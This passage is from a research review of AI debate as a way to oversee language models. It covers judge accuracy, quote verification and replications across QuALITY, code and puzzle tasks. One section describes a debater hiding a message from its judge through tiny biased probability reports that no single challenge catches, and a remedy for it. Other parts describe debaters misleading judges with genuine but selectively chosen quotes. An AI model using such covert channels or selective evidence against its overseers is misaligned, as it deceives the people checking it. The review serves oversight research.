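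According to the researchers, training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending incorrect ones, so selection had more to add on the incorrect side, where it could pick out deceptive approaches that the models seldom used. Part of the fall in accuracy under consultancy was arithmetic, because a consultant that persuaded the judge 100% of the time would leave accuracy at 50%. Khan and colleagues added this end point to the data when they drew their trend line.

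With the same stories and the same judge, best-of-N helped incorrect consultants more than correct ones. This rules out the simple explanation that best-of-N improved the debate result merely by picking out more accurate arguments. In debate, unlike consultancy, an equally optimised opponent could answer back. The human judges' mistakes also suggest that having an opponent matters. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the incorrect answer. In a debate, the other side has a reason to present that evidence without being asked.

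### How much of the slope is due to skill?

The advantage was almost bound to rise somewhat with skill. A debater that misreads the story and quotes nothing relevant leaves the judge guessing, so accuracy is about 50% and the advantage is zero. Any debater good enough to inform the judge will have a larger advantage. Whether the advantage keeps growing among debaters that are already competent matters more, and the evidence for that is weaker than a reader might expect from a chart with 20 points.

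The 20 debaters come from only four models, one of which supplies a single debater, so they are not independent cases. In addition, 25 of the 40 pairings were between two versions of the same model. If GPT-4-Turbo had a large advantage and GPT-3.5-Turbo a small one for reasons other than skill, a line through all 20 points would still slope upwards.

Comparing versions of one model avoids much of this problem, and best-of-N produced large differences between versions. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 attempts at each argument beat its plain version 77.4% of the time, which implies a gain of more than 200 Elo points. When Khan and colleagues plotted only the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, judge accuracy still rose with persuasiveness. This is the best evidence in the paper that skill matters and not just the choice of model, though it comes from two models and from a range that ends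 where GPT-4-Turbo levels off.

The result also comes from debaters whose arguments GPT-4-Turbo both selected and judged. In deployment the judge would often be a person, whose preferences a scoring model can only approximate. Khan and colleagues ran two tests in which the selector and judge were different models. First, they let GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, choose the arguments while GPT-4-Turbo still judged. Accuracy fell, and its relationship with debater skill weakened. However, GPT-4-Base selected poorly, strongly preferring whichever answer was in one position. The researchers also assumed that the debaters kept their old ratings, although a different selector may have changed how persuasive they were. Second, they had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge debates whose arguments GPT-4-Turbo had chosen. Both were more accurate when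 the debaters were stronger. The trend can therefore persist when the selector and judge differ, but using the same model for both probably made it steeper in the main experiment.

The results with human judges fit this pattern. The headline figure of 88% comes from just one debater, but shortly after the main test, Khan and colleagues gave the human judges 32 new questions argued by two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Pooled over three model judges, their ratings were 79 and −60, compared with 141 for GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. People were clearly less accurate with the weaker debaters, as the model judges had been. But their accuracy was about the same with both, even though those two were rated more than twice as far apart as Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models are persuaded by different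 things.

Within the GPT-4 family, extra optimisation did not visibly improve human judges' accuracy. Before the main test, the researchers ran seven smaller rounds to refine their set-up, beginning with a GPT-4 debater that used neither best-of-N nor critiques. Accuracy in debates that judges read without taking part stayed between 86% and 92% in every round, including the final one, which used best-of-16 to choose the most persuasive of 16 arguments. The questions and prompts changed between rounds, so these figures could hide a modest trend. Overall, there is evidence that better models helped human judges, but little evidence about how much further gains in debater skill would help.

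(That first round used the same version of GPT-4 with which Michael and colleagues had found no benefit from debate. This time debate did beat consultancy. Michael and colleagues had suspected that their prompts did not bring out the model's full ability, and the later result makes this plausible, although the judges and the format had changed as well.)

### What the debaters may have been getting better at

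QuALITY questions especially reward finding the right passage. Khan and colleagues listed the truthful side's poor use of quotations as a factor in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong. Often the debater had not used a line in the story that settled the question or refuted the other side. A stronger reader would find such lines more often, and since the stories contain more of them for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, better reading should help the truthful side more.

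Elasky and colleagues take a similar view of the QuALITY work as a whole. They note that debate helps less when the judge can see the passage, and infer that some of the gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. The 2022 experiments fit this reading, since their judges had the story and gained from quotations but not from arguments.

If this is right, the widening advantage is real but may not carry over to problems that can't be settled by pointing to a sentence in a text. The advantage also depends on the judge being able to trust the quotations, because a judge who hasn't read the story has no other way to tell a true account from an invented one.

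### Criticism of the title, and a replication

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* sounds like a general law. When the authors announced the paper online in February 2024, one reader objected that people who read only the title, including people working on AI governance, would believe the authors had shown such a law. He suggested changing "Leads" to "Led". Another reader thought the title was acceptable but the abstract was too broad, because it did not mention that the results came from a single dataset or that the debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had read the story. He had also heard of failures on other tasks and wanted the paper to be more open about them.

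Khan and colleagues largely agreed. One of them replied that they had tested the link between debater ratings and judge accuracy only on QuALITY, and that he would like to see others try it elsewhere. The abstract in the conference proceedings still has the general wording. The version they posted on 25 July 2024 keeps the title, but the sentence with the main result begins "On the QuALITY comprehension task".

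Khan and colleagues report in an appendix that, before settling on QuALITY, they had GPT-4 debate and judge questions from ten standard test sets with nothing hidden from the judge. On nine of the ten, this worked less well than asking the model directly. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did not benefit from debates between GPT-4 debaters either. They attributed these failures to the limits of the models of the time, and one of them said in the online discussion that a few weeks of attempts were not strong evidence against debate. These trials tested whether debate helped at all and did not compare debaters of different strengths. However, they show that the researchers reported the widening advantage on a task they had chosen partly because debate worked there.

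Another reader had expected the researchers to make the debaters more persuasive by training them against the judge, and was surprised that they instead picked the best of several samples (best-of-N). The researchers replied that best-of-N is a reasonable stand-in for a moderate amount of training, but agreed that training would apply more pressure and produce a wider range of skill.

A small replication has since supported the basic finding that debate helps. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, ran the original code on 40 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and no best-of-N selection, for about $60. The judge was right on 33 of the 40 questions after a debate (82.5%) and on 16 without one (40%). Its accuracy after a debate was close to the 85% it reached when it could read the story. (Consultancy did worse than debate, though Fleming's figures for it are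 inconsistent. The judge's scores with correct and incorrect consultants average 65%, but the table gives 57.5%.)

Fleming used debaters of only one strength, so the replication could not show whether the advantage widens with skill. Its 82.5% is higher than the 76% that Khan and colleagues reported for debaters with best-of-16, but this is weak evidence against widening because, with only 40 questions, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 68% to 91%.

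## How much does the advantage depend on verified quotes?

Quotes that the judge can trust probably account for much of the truthful side's advantage on QuALITY. When Khan and colleagues varied what debaters could show the judge, accuracy was lowest with arguments alone and highest with quotes alone. They ran this test at only one level of debater skill, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would still grow with skill without trusted quotes.

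### How the quote tool works

The prompt tells debaters to put every quotation from the story between a pair of tags. A short program then checks whether each tagged quotation exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks it as verified or unverified. It doesn't check quotations without tags, which the judge should also treat as unverified. Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow. Model judges saw the marks as text, with an instruction to trust only verified quotes.

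The tool should favour the truthful side because it makes it harder for the false side to pass off invented quotes as real. In the debate about Teena and Eddie, the false side could have made up a line in which Eddie starts his physics lesson halfway up a hill. The truthful side could have denied it, but the judge would have had no way to tell which side was right. With the tool, the judge would see the invented line marked as unverified.

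The tool checks only the wording of quotes, so in the real debate it could not detect that the false side's quotes about isotopes came from the wrong scene. It also gives a debater who miscopies one word the same mark as one who invents a whole sentence.

The marks only help if the judge uses them, and at first the model judge did not. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by taking finished debates and relabelling one side's verified quotes as unverified. With their early prompts, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they relabelled. After they rewrote the prompt to explain the system more explicitly, accuracy was high when the false side's quotes were marked unverified and low when the truthful side's were. The relabelled quotes were genuine, so the judge was reacting to the label. Even so, the researchers list believing unverified quotes among the known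 biases of their model judges.

### Taking away the quotes or the arguments

In the main test of the tool, GPT-4-Turbo debaters using best-of-16 argued before a GPT-4-Turbo judge with both arguments and quotes (the usual protocol), with arguments alone, or with quotes alone. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, and much more accurate with quotes alone than with both. Accuracy followed the same order in consultancy. Because both sides in the debates were copies of one model, the correct-answer advantage must have followed this order too.

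Khan and colleagues attribute the low accuracy without quotes to how easy it is to lie when nothing can contradict the liar. They also infer that any free-form argument helps the false side, which can use it to explain away awkward evidence or give a genuine quote a misleading context. They kept the arguments anyway because debates with them are more natural for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

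The result agrees with the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, whose human judges also did best with quotations and no arguments. Elasky and Nakasako report something similar for coding and reasoning tasks, where judges were at least as accurate without the speeches in nearly every condition. An opponent is still useful in a debate of quotes alone, because the truthful side can answer a misleading quote with a better one.

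Measuring the tool's effect on the trend would require running both weak and strong debaters without it. The trend might well reverse, because a strong model on the false side could invent a consistent story and adapt it to every objection, while a weak one may contradict itself. But a strong model on the truthful side might also be better at drawing out contradictions, and the test doesn't show which effect would be larger.

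*Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* lists three other studies that hid the story from the judge, by Radhakrishnan, by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. All three gave the judge verified quotes, as did *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained its debaters. These experiments therefore don't show how much the advantage depends on verified quotes.

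Khan and colleagues accept this limit and claim their results only for debates where the judge can see verified evidence. They expect other subjects to need their own versions of the tool, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. Some evidence will be harder to handle, because a debate about a scientific question might draw on a whole literature instead of one story of about 8,000 tokens, and a strong model may know things from its training that it can't trace to any source.

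### Is debater skill mostly skill at finding evidence?

In self-play debates, Khan and colleagues found that the stronger versions within each family of models used more verified quotes. Stronger debaters also tended to use longer quotes, while weaker ones repeated themselves more. Claude models quoted most often but in short fragments. The researchers counted a quote as fake if it was more than seven words long and had nothing in common with the text, and GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer of these than Claude or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers think this reliable quoting is probably one reason for GPT-4-Turbo's high rating.

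This link is partly built into the methods that made the debaters stronger. In best-of-N, the tool marks the quotes in each candidate argument before the scoring model reads it, so the model is more likely to select a candidate with verified quotes. In critique-and-refinement, the critic is told to point out quotes that are repetitive or don't match the story. Both methods directly reward good quoting, along with whatever else makes an argument persuasive.

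Better searching alone could widen the advantage. Suppose every story contains one line that settles the question, and the judge is always right if the truthful side quotes it and guesses otherwise. If weak debaters find the line 20% of the time and strong debaters find it 50% of the time, the judge is right in 60% of weak debates and 75% of strong ones. The correct-answer advantage would grow from about 70 to 190 Elo points, although the strong debaters would be no better at exposing a lie. The larger figure is close to the 200 points that the best debaters had in front of the model judge.

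Such a gain would still be useful, since a judge who can't read the source needs someone to search it. But it would only weakly support the 2018 proposal's claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The false side would lose because the source contained a decisive sentence and a better reader found it.

The mistakes of human judges suggest that searching for quotes mattered more than rebuttal. Over the whole test, judges chose the wrong answer in 161 of 953 judgements. Khan and colleagues read the transcript behind each error alongside the relevant parts of the story and recorded every cause they could identify. In the debates, the truthful side's bad choice of quotes contributed to far more errors than its failure to answer its opponent.

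| What contributed to the wrong verdict | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|
| Truthful side chose its quotes badly | 67% |
| Truthful side did not answer its opponent adequately | 26% |
| Correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes | 26% |
| Judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| Correct answer required large inferences beyond the text | 14% |
| Truthful side used unverified quotes | 0% |

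The last row shows that GPT-4-Turbo almost always copied quotes accurately, but it still chose badly among genuine quotes. Judges depended heavily on that choice. Of the 21 judges, 16 filled in a questionnaire partway through the project, and 13 of those said they mostly relied on quotes to decide.

If the truthful side's advantage came mainly from rebuttal, longer debates should also help. But when the same debaters continued for up to six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy clearly fell after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's remained steady. Two other findings are more favourable to rebuttal. The scoring model rated the false side's arguments less convincing in each successive round and the truthful side's more convincing, and none of the people who filled in the questionnaire said they usually made up their minds after the first round.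 Rebuttal may well have helped, but these debaters' clearest remaining weakness was in finding evidence.

### True statements can still carry a hidden message

Verification can't control which true things a debater chooses to show. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that has an aim besides winning. In their example, the debater argues, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe, but also aims to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It has plenty of evidence that would prove the bridge unsafe, so it picks the evidence that points towards poor maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also receives a suggestion about the cause, which nobody was debating.

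They prove a mathematical version of this for the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in which a person checks only one disputed step. A debater works through a long computation and reports, at every step, the probability that the next bit will be a 1. The opponent makes its own estimate and can challenge the report. Both estimates come from random samples, so the opponent has to tolerate small differences, and this tolerance leaves room for a hidden message. The debater raises every report by a small amount Δ to send one message and lowers every report by Δ to send the other. No single report is wrong enough for a successful challenge. But over *T* steps, the information in the transcript about the hidden message grows at least in proportion to

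$$\Delta^2\,T$$

until it levels off, because by then the transcript has revealed much of what there was to reveal. A small enough Δ barely changes the debater's chance of winning.

The nudges have to be very small. With the constants in the theorem, Δ must stay below 1/2,400 even for the computations that are least sensitive to error. If every true probability were one half, a reader who counted the 1s would need almost six million steps to identify the message with 98% reliability, so this channel looks impractical. A debater choosing among pieces of evidence in ordinary language has far more freedom, as in the bridge example, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

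The theorem also measures how much information the transcript reveals, not whether it changes a judge's beliefs. Holland and colleagues are motivated by the effect on beliefs, since framing can affect how people interpret even truthful evidence, and they cite work in which language models manipulated beliefs without stating direct falsehoods. Their theorems don't show that a judge would notice the hidden message or be misled by it.

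A partial remedy lets the opponent challenge a series of reports that lean in the same direction, even if each is acceptable alone. Averaging over *W* steps can catch nudges that are smaller by a factor of √*W*, so a window of 100 steps catches nudges a tenth of the size. With this rule, an honest debater defending a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose nudges are large enough to catch wins at most one time in 150. However, the judge has to do more checking.

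A hidden message of this kind would not change the correct-answer advantage, which depends only on verdicts. But in a debate about a hidden story, the same freedom to choose which lines to quote can change the verdict, even when every quote is real, as were all the lines about isotopes that the false side quoted.

### When all the evidence is genuine

Debaters can't fake evidence in a game where they can only reveal pixels of an image. In their 2018 experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two search programs then took turns revealing pixels to it. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9% with six pixels chosen in a debate, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it couldn't show whether a single program choosing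 all the pixels would have done as well.

An August 2026 version of the game adds this comparison and varies the players' strength. It divides each image into 36 squares and shows the judge four of them. The consultant names a class, such as "7" or "shirt", and reveals the four squares that best support it. In debate, one player names a class and reveals two squares, and an opponent reveals the other two to lower the judge's confidence in that class. The strongest players always make their best move, the weakest reveal squares at random, and those in between pick at random from their best few moves.

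Players in this game choose their own answers, whereas debaters on QuALITY have to defend the answer they are given. The main measure is how often the first player names the true class, which shows whether a player that seeks only the judge's approval has a reason to name it. This is different from a correct-answer advantage.

The experiment used three image collections, each in its original form and in a "whitened" form, which removes the simple statistical differences between classes so that a linear classifier can only guess. The judge learned from random squares and was then frozen, so it didn't adapt to the players. The table shows how often the named class was correct. In debate, the players took turns, one square at a time.

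| Images | Weakest players, either protocol | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Handwritten digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Animals and vehicles | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Animals and vehicles, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

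Consultancy got worse on all six sets as the consultant became stronger, by 3 to 23 percentage points, as it had on QuALITY. Debate stayed roughly flat instead of rising. Even at the debater strength where it did best, debate was never more than 2.9 points above the result for players who revealed squares at random.

The weakest players did well because they named the class that the judge favoured on average over every possible choice of squares, which was usually the true one. Choosing squares carefully could help little beyond that. A strong consultant could instead search for the rare sets of squares that fooled the judge, and in debate the opponent helped mainly by making this harder. Random lines from a story would seldom answer a question about it, so debaters on QuALITY had much more to gain from choosing their evidence well. This may be why accuracy rose on QuALITY but not in the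 game with squares.

Debate does better when measured by the judge's own guesses. The judge recognised 60.6% of the handwritten digits from four random squares, and 89.9% after a debate between the strongest players. It improved on all six sets, although only from 31.0% to 33.3% on the whitened animals and vehicles. Strong debaters therefore revealed more informative squares, even though their own answers were not correct more often.

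Most of debate's lead over consultancy disappeared when the researchers trained judges on the squares that players chose. When these judges could also see the class that the first player had named, they were right about 94% of the time on handwritten digits in both consultancy and the best form of debate. On whitened images of clothing, they were right 75.5% of the time in consultancy and 76.1% in the best form of debate. The judges had learned to usually accept the named class but still penalise lies that the squares exposed, which kept a lone consultant mostly honest. These players all searched for their best moves, so the results can't show how debate changes with skill. But the results suggest that debate was ahead with a frozen judge mainly because the opponent prevented errors that the judge would otherwise have made.

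## Does the advantage widen in mathematics, code and science?

Experiments in mathematics, code and science give little sign that the advantage widens as debaters become more skilled. On open tasks, where the judge sees everything the debaters see, debaters usually do better when they argue for the correct answer, but in the largest experiment this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. Debate has still helped judges on some open tasks, mostly when the judge had practice reading debates or when a debater was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.

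### Nine tasks and five debaters

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used nine tasks with 128 questions each and turned every question into a choice between two answers. On three of them, debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read, and a tool verified the quotes as in the QuALITY experiments.

| Task | Questions | Hidden text | Source of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
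| QuALITY | Science-fiction stories | The story | The option that readers found most tempting |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article | The opposite answer |
| GPQA with explanations | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the answer | Random option |
| GPQA | The same science questions | None | Random option |
| MMLU | School and college subjects | None | Random option |
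| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods | None | Random option |
| GSM8K | School mathematics, answered with short programs | None | A model's program that gave a different result |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | None | The correct reasoning with its statements negated |
| MMMU | College questions with images | None | Random option |

To study skill, the researchers set five debaters against one another: Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4. Each side wrote only an opening argument, without seeing the other's, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the winner. The researchers sampled 512 pairings, equally from each dataset, and calculated the debaters' ratings from the results.

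All five debaters had higher ratings when arguing for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and arguing for the truth was easiest on the open tasks. But the advantage grew only slightly with overall skill on the hidden-text tasks and showed no clear trend on the open ones.

Kenton and colleagues also compared debater ratings with how often the judge was right. On hidden-text tasks, the judge was more accurate when the debaters were stronger. On open tasks, ratings and judge accuracy both varied less between debaters. Across all tasks, the gain was modest, and smaller and less consistent than the one Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues call their result a weakly positive sign for debate and suggest that the earlier finding may not carry over reliably to other tasks.

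Kenton and colleagues plot the ratings with 95% intervals and describe the trends only in words, but we can estimate from the number of debates how large a trend they could have detected. Three of the five debaters couldn't read images, so the 512 pairings probably came from the eight text tasks, 64 from each. If each pairing was a single debate, the five open text tasks supplied 320 debates, and each debater argued about 64 times on each side. A win rate based on 64 debates has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The margin for a debater's advantage is then roughly ±150 points on their rating scale, before allowing for uncertainty about its opponents. The best debaters in Khan and colleagues' study had an advantage of about 250 points on the same scale. Kenton and colleagues could therefore have missed a moderate upward trend on open tasks, and the slight rise on hidden-text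 tasks, which is based on even fewer debates, could be chance.

### Why the result might differ from QuALITY

The most important difference is probably that the judge can often work out the answer to an open question alone. Suppose it knows the answer to 70% of the questions, guesses on the rest, and learns nothing from the debates. It would still be right 85% of the time, which is an advantage of about 300 points for the truthful side by Khan and colleagues' version of the Elo formula. A positive advantage on open tasks is therefore weaker evidence for debate than one on QuALITY, where a judge without the story could only guess.

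A knowledgeable judge also makes debaters look closer in strength. Suppose the judge can't answer 30% of the questions, and on those a strong debater beats a weak one 70% of the time. On the rest, the debater with the correct answer always wins, and each debater has it half the time. The strong debater then wins only 56% of debates overall, and the measured gap shrinks from about 147 Elo points to 42. Kenton and colleagues give a similar explanation for their own result, which is that judges depend more on debaters for information they can't get themselves.

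The researchers' main judge was as capable as the best debaters and more capable than the others, whereas debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters. They therefore repeated the test with the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge and got broadly similar results, except that the Gemma debater did relatively better. Judge bias may also have distorted the ratings, since both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because they favoured arguments from models in their own family. With only five debaters, one inaccurate rating can easily hide or create a trend.

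The wrong answers also differed. Even a weak debater can defeat an implausible option chosen at random, so a stronger debater can add little. But this can't be the full explanation, because the wrong answers in GSM8K came from a model's failed attempts and were probably plausible.

Using one turn instead of three probably made little difference to the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues tested this separately, with Gemini 1.5 Pro on both sides, and found no significant effect. The single turn matters more for using the experiment to test the theory of debate, which depends on debaters challenging each other's claims. They can't do that when each writes a single turn simultaneously, so the ratings measure who writes the more convincing opening argument.

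The range of skill was also narrow in the most important cases. Best-of-4 seemed to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating, but in a separate test it did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mildly negative sign for training debaters, because best-of-N is a stand-in for training.

### Errors that a better debater could not fix

The researchers also read 24 complete debates on open tasks in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had chosen the wrong answer. Half were about logic puzzles from PrOntoQA. In 11 of those 12, the judge made a logical error, often after the truthful side had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. Only one loss was due to poor debating by the truthful side.

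The 12 debates from TruthfulQA went wrong in more varied ways. In six, the question was ambiguous and the false side found a reading that suited its answer. In two, the truthful side argued badly. In another two, the false side drew an inattentive judge towards only part of the question. In one, the judge made a logical mistake, and the last depended on outside information that the judge could not check.

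The truthful side's arguments accounted for only three of the 24 errors. On QuALITY, in contrast, its poor choice of quotes contributed to two thirds of human judges' wrong verdicts. A stronger debater can find a better quote, but it can't easily help a judge who has already read the right objection and failed to follow it. The sample is small and covers only two tasks, but it suggests that the judge's reasoning limited accuracy on open tasks more than the debaters' skill did.

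Comparing debate with unaided judgment gives a similar result. On the open text tasks, debate significantly improved only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than alone, perhaps because it was too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself, much as GPT-4 had in most of Khan and colleagues' trials without hidden text. On scientific claims with nothing hidden from the judges, Carro and colleagues found that debate made humans more accurate but had mixed effects on weaker models.

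Kenton and colleagues suspect that a lack of practice is partly responsible. Developers train and test models on answering questions directly, and models see far fewer examples of judging a debate. Telling the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict did not help and sometimes made them less accurate, perhaps because weak judges then followed their own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate.

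### Smaller tests with other models

A follow-up on LessWrong, an online forum, tested the same question on school mathematics with more varied debaters. The researchers generated wrong answers with worked solutions for 100 GSM8K problems. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then debated one another in a round robin before four judges. Debate did not consistently beat a judge working alone, and more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate.

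The judges also disagreed about which debaters were persuasive. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Llama 2 7B sided most often with the larger Llama 2 13B. The two GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, but the two Llama judges did not. An Elo rating on such a task partly measures how well a debater's style suits the judge, and there is no reason for that kind of persuasiveness to favour the truth.

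Another experiment supports Kenton and colleagues' suspicion about practice. It used questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong answer to each. Copies of GPT-4o debated, and two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, judged after training on example debates. The experimenters also trained "blind" judges on the same questions without debates. Both judge models were about six percentage points more accurate with debates than without.

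The trained GPT-3.5 judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, as on QuALITY. Without this training, GPT-3.5 was no more accurate than the blind judge, whichever debater it judged. So training a judge to read debates may be enough to restore the link between debater skill and judge accuracy on an open task.

One reader suggested instead that accuracy might have fallen only because the judge was trained on GPT-4o's debates, and debates by weaker models differed more from its training data. The experimenter replied that the graph would look roughly the same with a separately trained judge for each debater. The range of skill was also small, since best-of-4 did not significantly change GPT-4o's rating.

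A project at New York University tried to use people instead. Judges with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with models arguing for each. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the researchers dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers on easy questions. A truthful side that wins against such an opponent may owe its advantage to the model's reluctance to defend the wrong answer. (The limits of debates in which models argue freely are also the subject of *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).)

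### Critics for code and grid puzzles

Elasky and colleagues changed the protocol so that neither debater has to defend an assigned answer. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes a solution to the problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge labels the solution right or wrong. The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks, which the researchers could score with hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require the solver to infer a rule and produce an exact grid.

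The proposer is often right, so a judge who approves every solution can have respectable accuracy. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. For right solutions, the F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of right solutions that the judge approves, *FP* the number of wrong ones it approves, and *FN* the number of right ones it rejects. They calculate the same score for wrong solutions, with approval and rejection exchanged, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

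Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 on right solutions and zero on wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.375. A judge that approves 45 of the right solutions and rejects 25 of the wrong ones has the same F1 on right solutions. Its accuracy is only ten points higher, at 70%, but its macro-F1 is 0.69.

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Debate helped in three of the five debater-judge pairings.

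| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain in macro-F1, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 63% | 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
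| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

When the judge had a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable figure. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic usually gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that would make the program fail. A second consultant, which solved the problem independently and defended its own answer, did not produce a similar gain on the programming tasks.

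One reader objected that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly. Consultancy encourages judges to agree, and a judge who guesses "right" 90% of the time scores lower than one who guesses "right" half the time, even though neither knows anything. The researchers calculated that this could explain about one point of the gain in the first pairing. The three gains were still between 13 and 14 points when they switched to balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right solutions approved and the share of wrong solutions rejected.

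### Being better than the judge at spotting errors

The table shows that a debater's lead over its judge in solving problems doesn't predict whether debate will help. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, but debate brought no improvement. Qwen3.5-122B led its judge by only 9 points, and debate raised macro-F1 by 14 points. The gpt-oss debater had almost the same lead as Qwen3.5-122B but made no measurable difference.

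Elasky and colleagues found that the difference between how well the critic and the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones was a better predictor of success. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better at this than the judge was when shown only the solution. In the other two, they were about equal. All the models, including those in the unsuccessful pairings, were better at checking solutions than at finding them, so a critic's skill at checking doesn't help if the judge checks equally well.

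The clearest support comes from a test in which the researchers kept the transcripts from the first pairing and changed only the judge, to Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.83 or 0.84 in debate, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

Their second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims, not simply summarise them. When they reviewed correct verdicts, they found signs of checking in at least 91% of the debates in the successful pairings. With a critic present, the gpt-oss judge checked in 31% of full debates, compared with 82% in consultancy.

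The evidence for this second condition is weaker. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether checking matters separately. A judge would gain little from examining the claims of a critic no better than itself. The reviews also covered only correct verdicts, which matters because, in a later analysis by the same team, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right but only 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too, but the researchers concluded that the judges were probably just accepting the critic's opinion much of the time.

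A judge who saw only the solution and the critic's opening did as well as one who saw the full debate, including rebuttals. In the successful pairings, the two gave the same verdict at least 94% of the time. The benefit therefore came from a second opinion, and there was little sign of the debaters narrowing their dispute, which the 2018 theory relies on.

In June 2026 the team added more than 700 competition mathematics problems. Debate beat consultancy with the larger Qwen pairing and with gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code. But consultancy was a poor baseline here because it made the gpt-oss judge worse. That judge scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution, 0.68 after the proposer defended it, and 0.75 after a debate, so the critic only undid the harm from one-sided advocacy. Only the larger Qwen judge clearly did better with a debate than with the solution alone (0.69 against 0.64).

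None of this measures an advantage for correct answers. The critic may agree with the proposer, which leaves no opposing side, and nobody tested how well the same model defends a wrong answer. The team also never varied the debaters while keeping the judge fixed. If only the debaters improved, the critic's lead over the judge should grow and make debate more useful, but the proposer would improve too. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. The truthful side's advantage would depend on which ability grew faster.

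### Making one side stronger at a time

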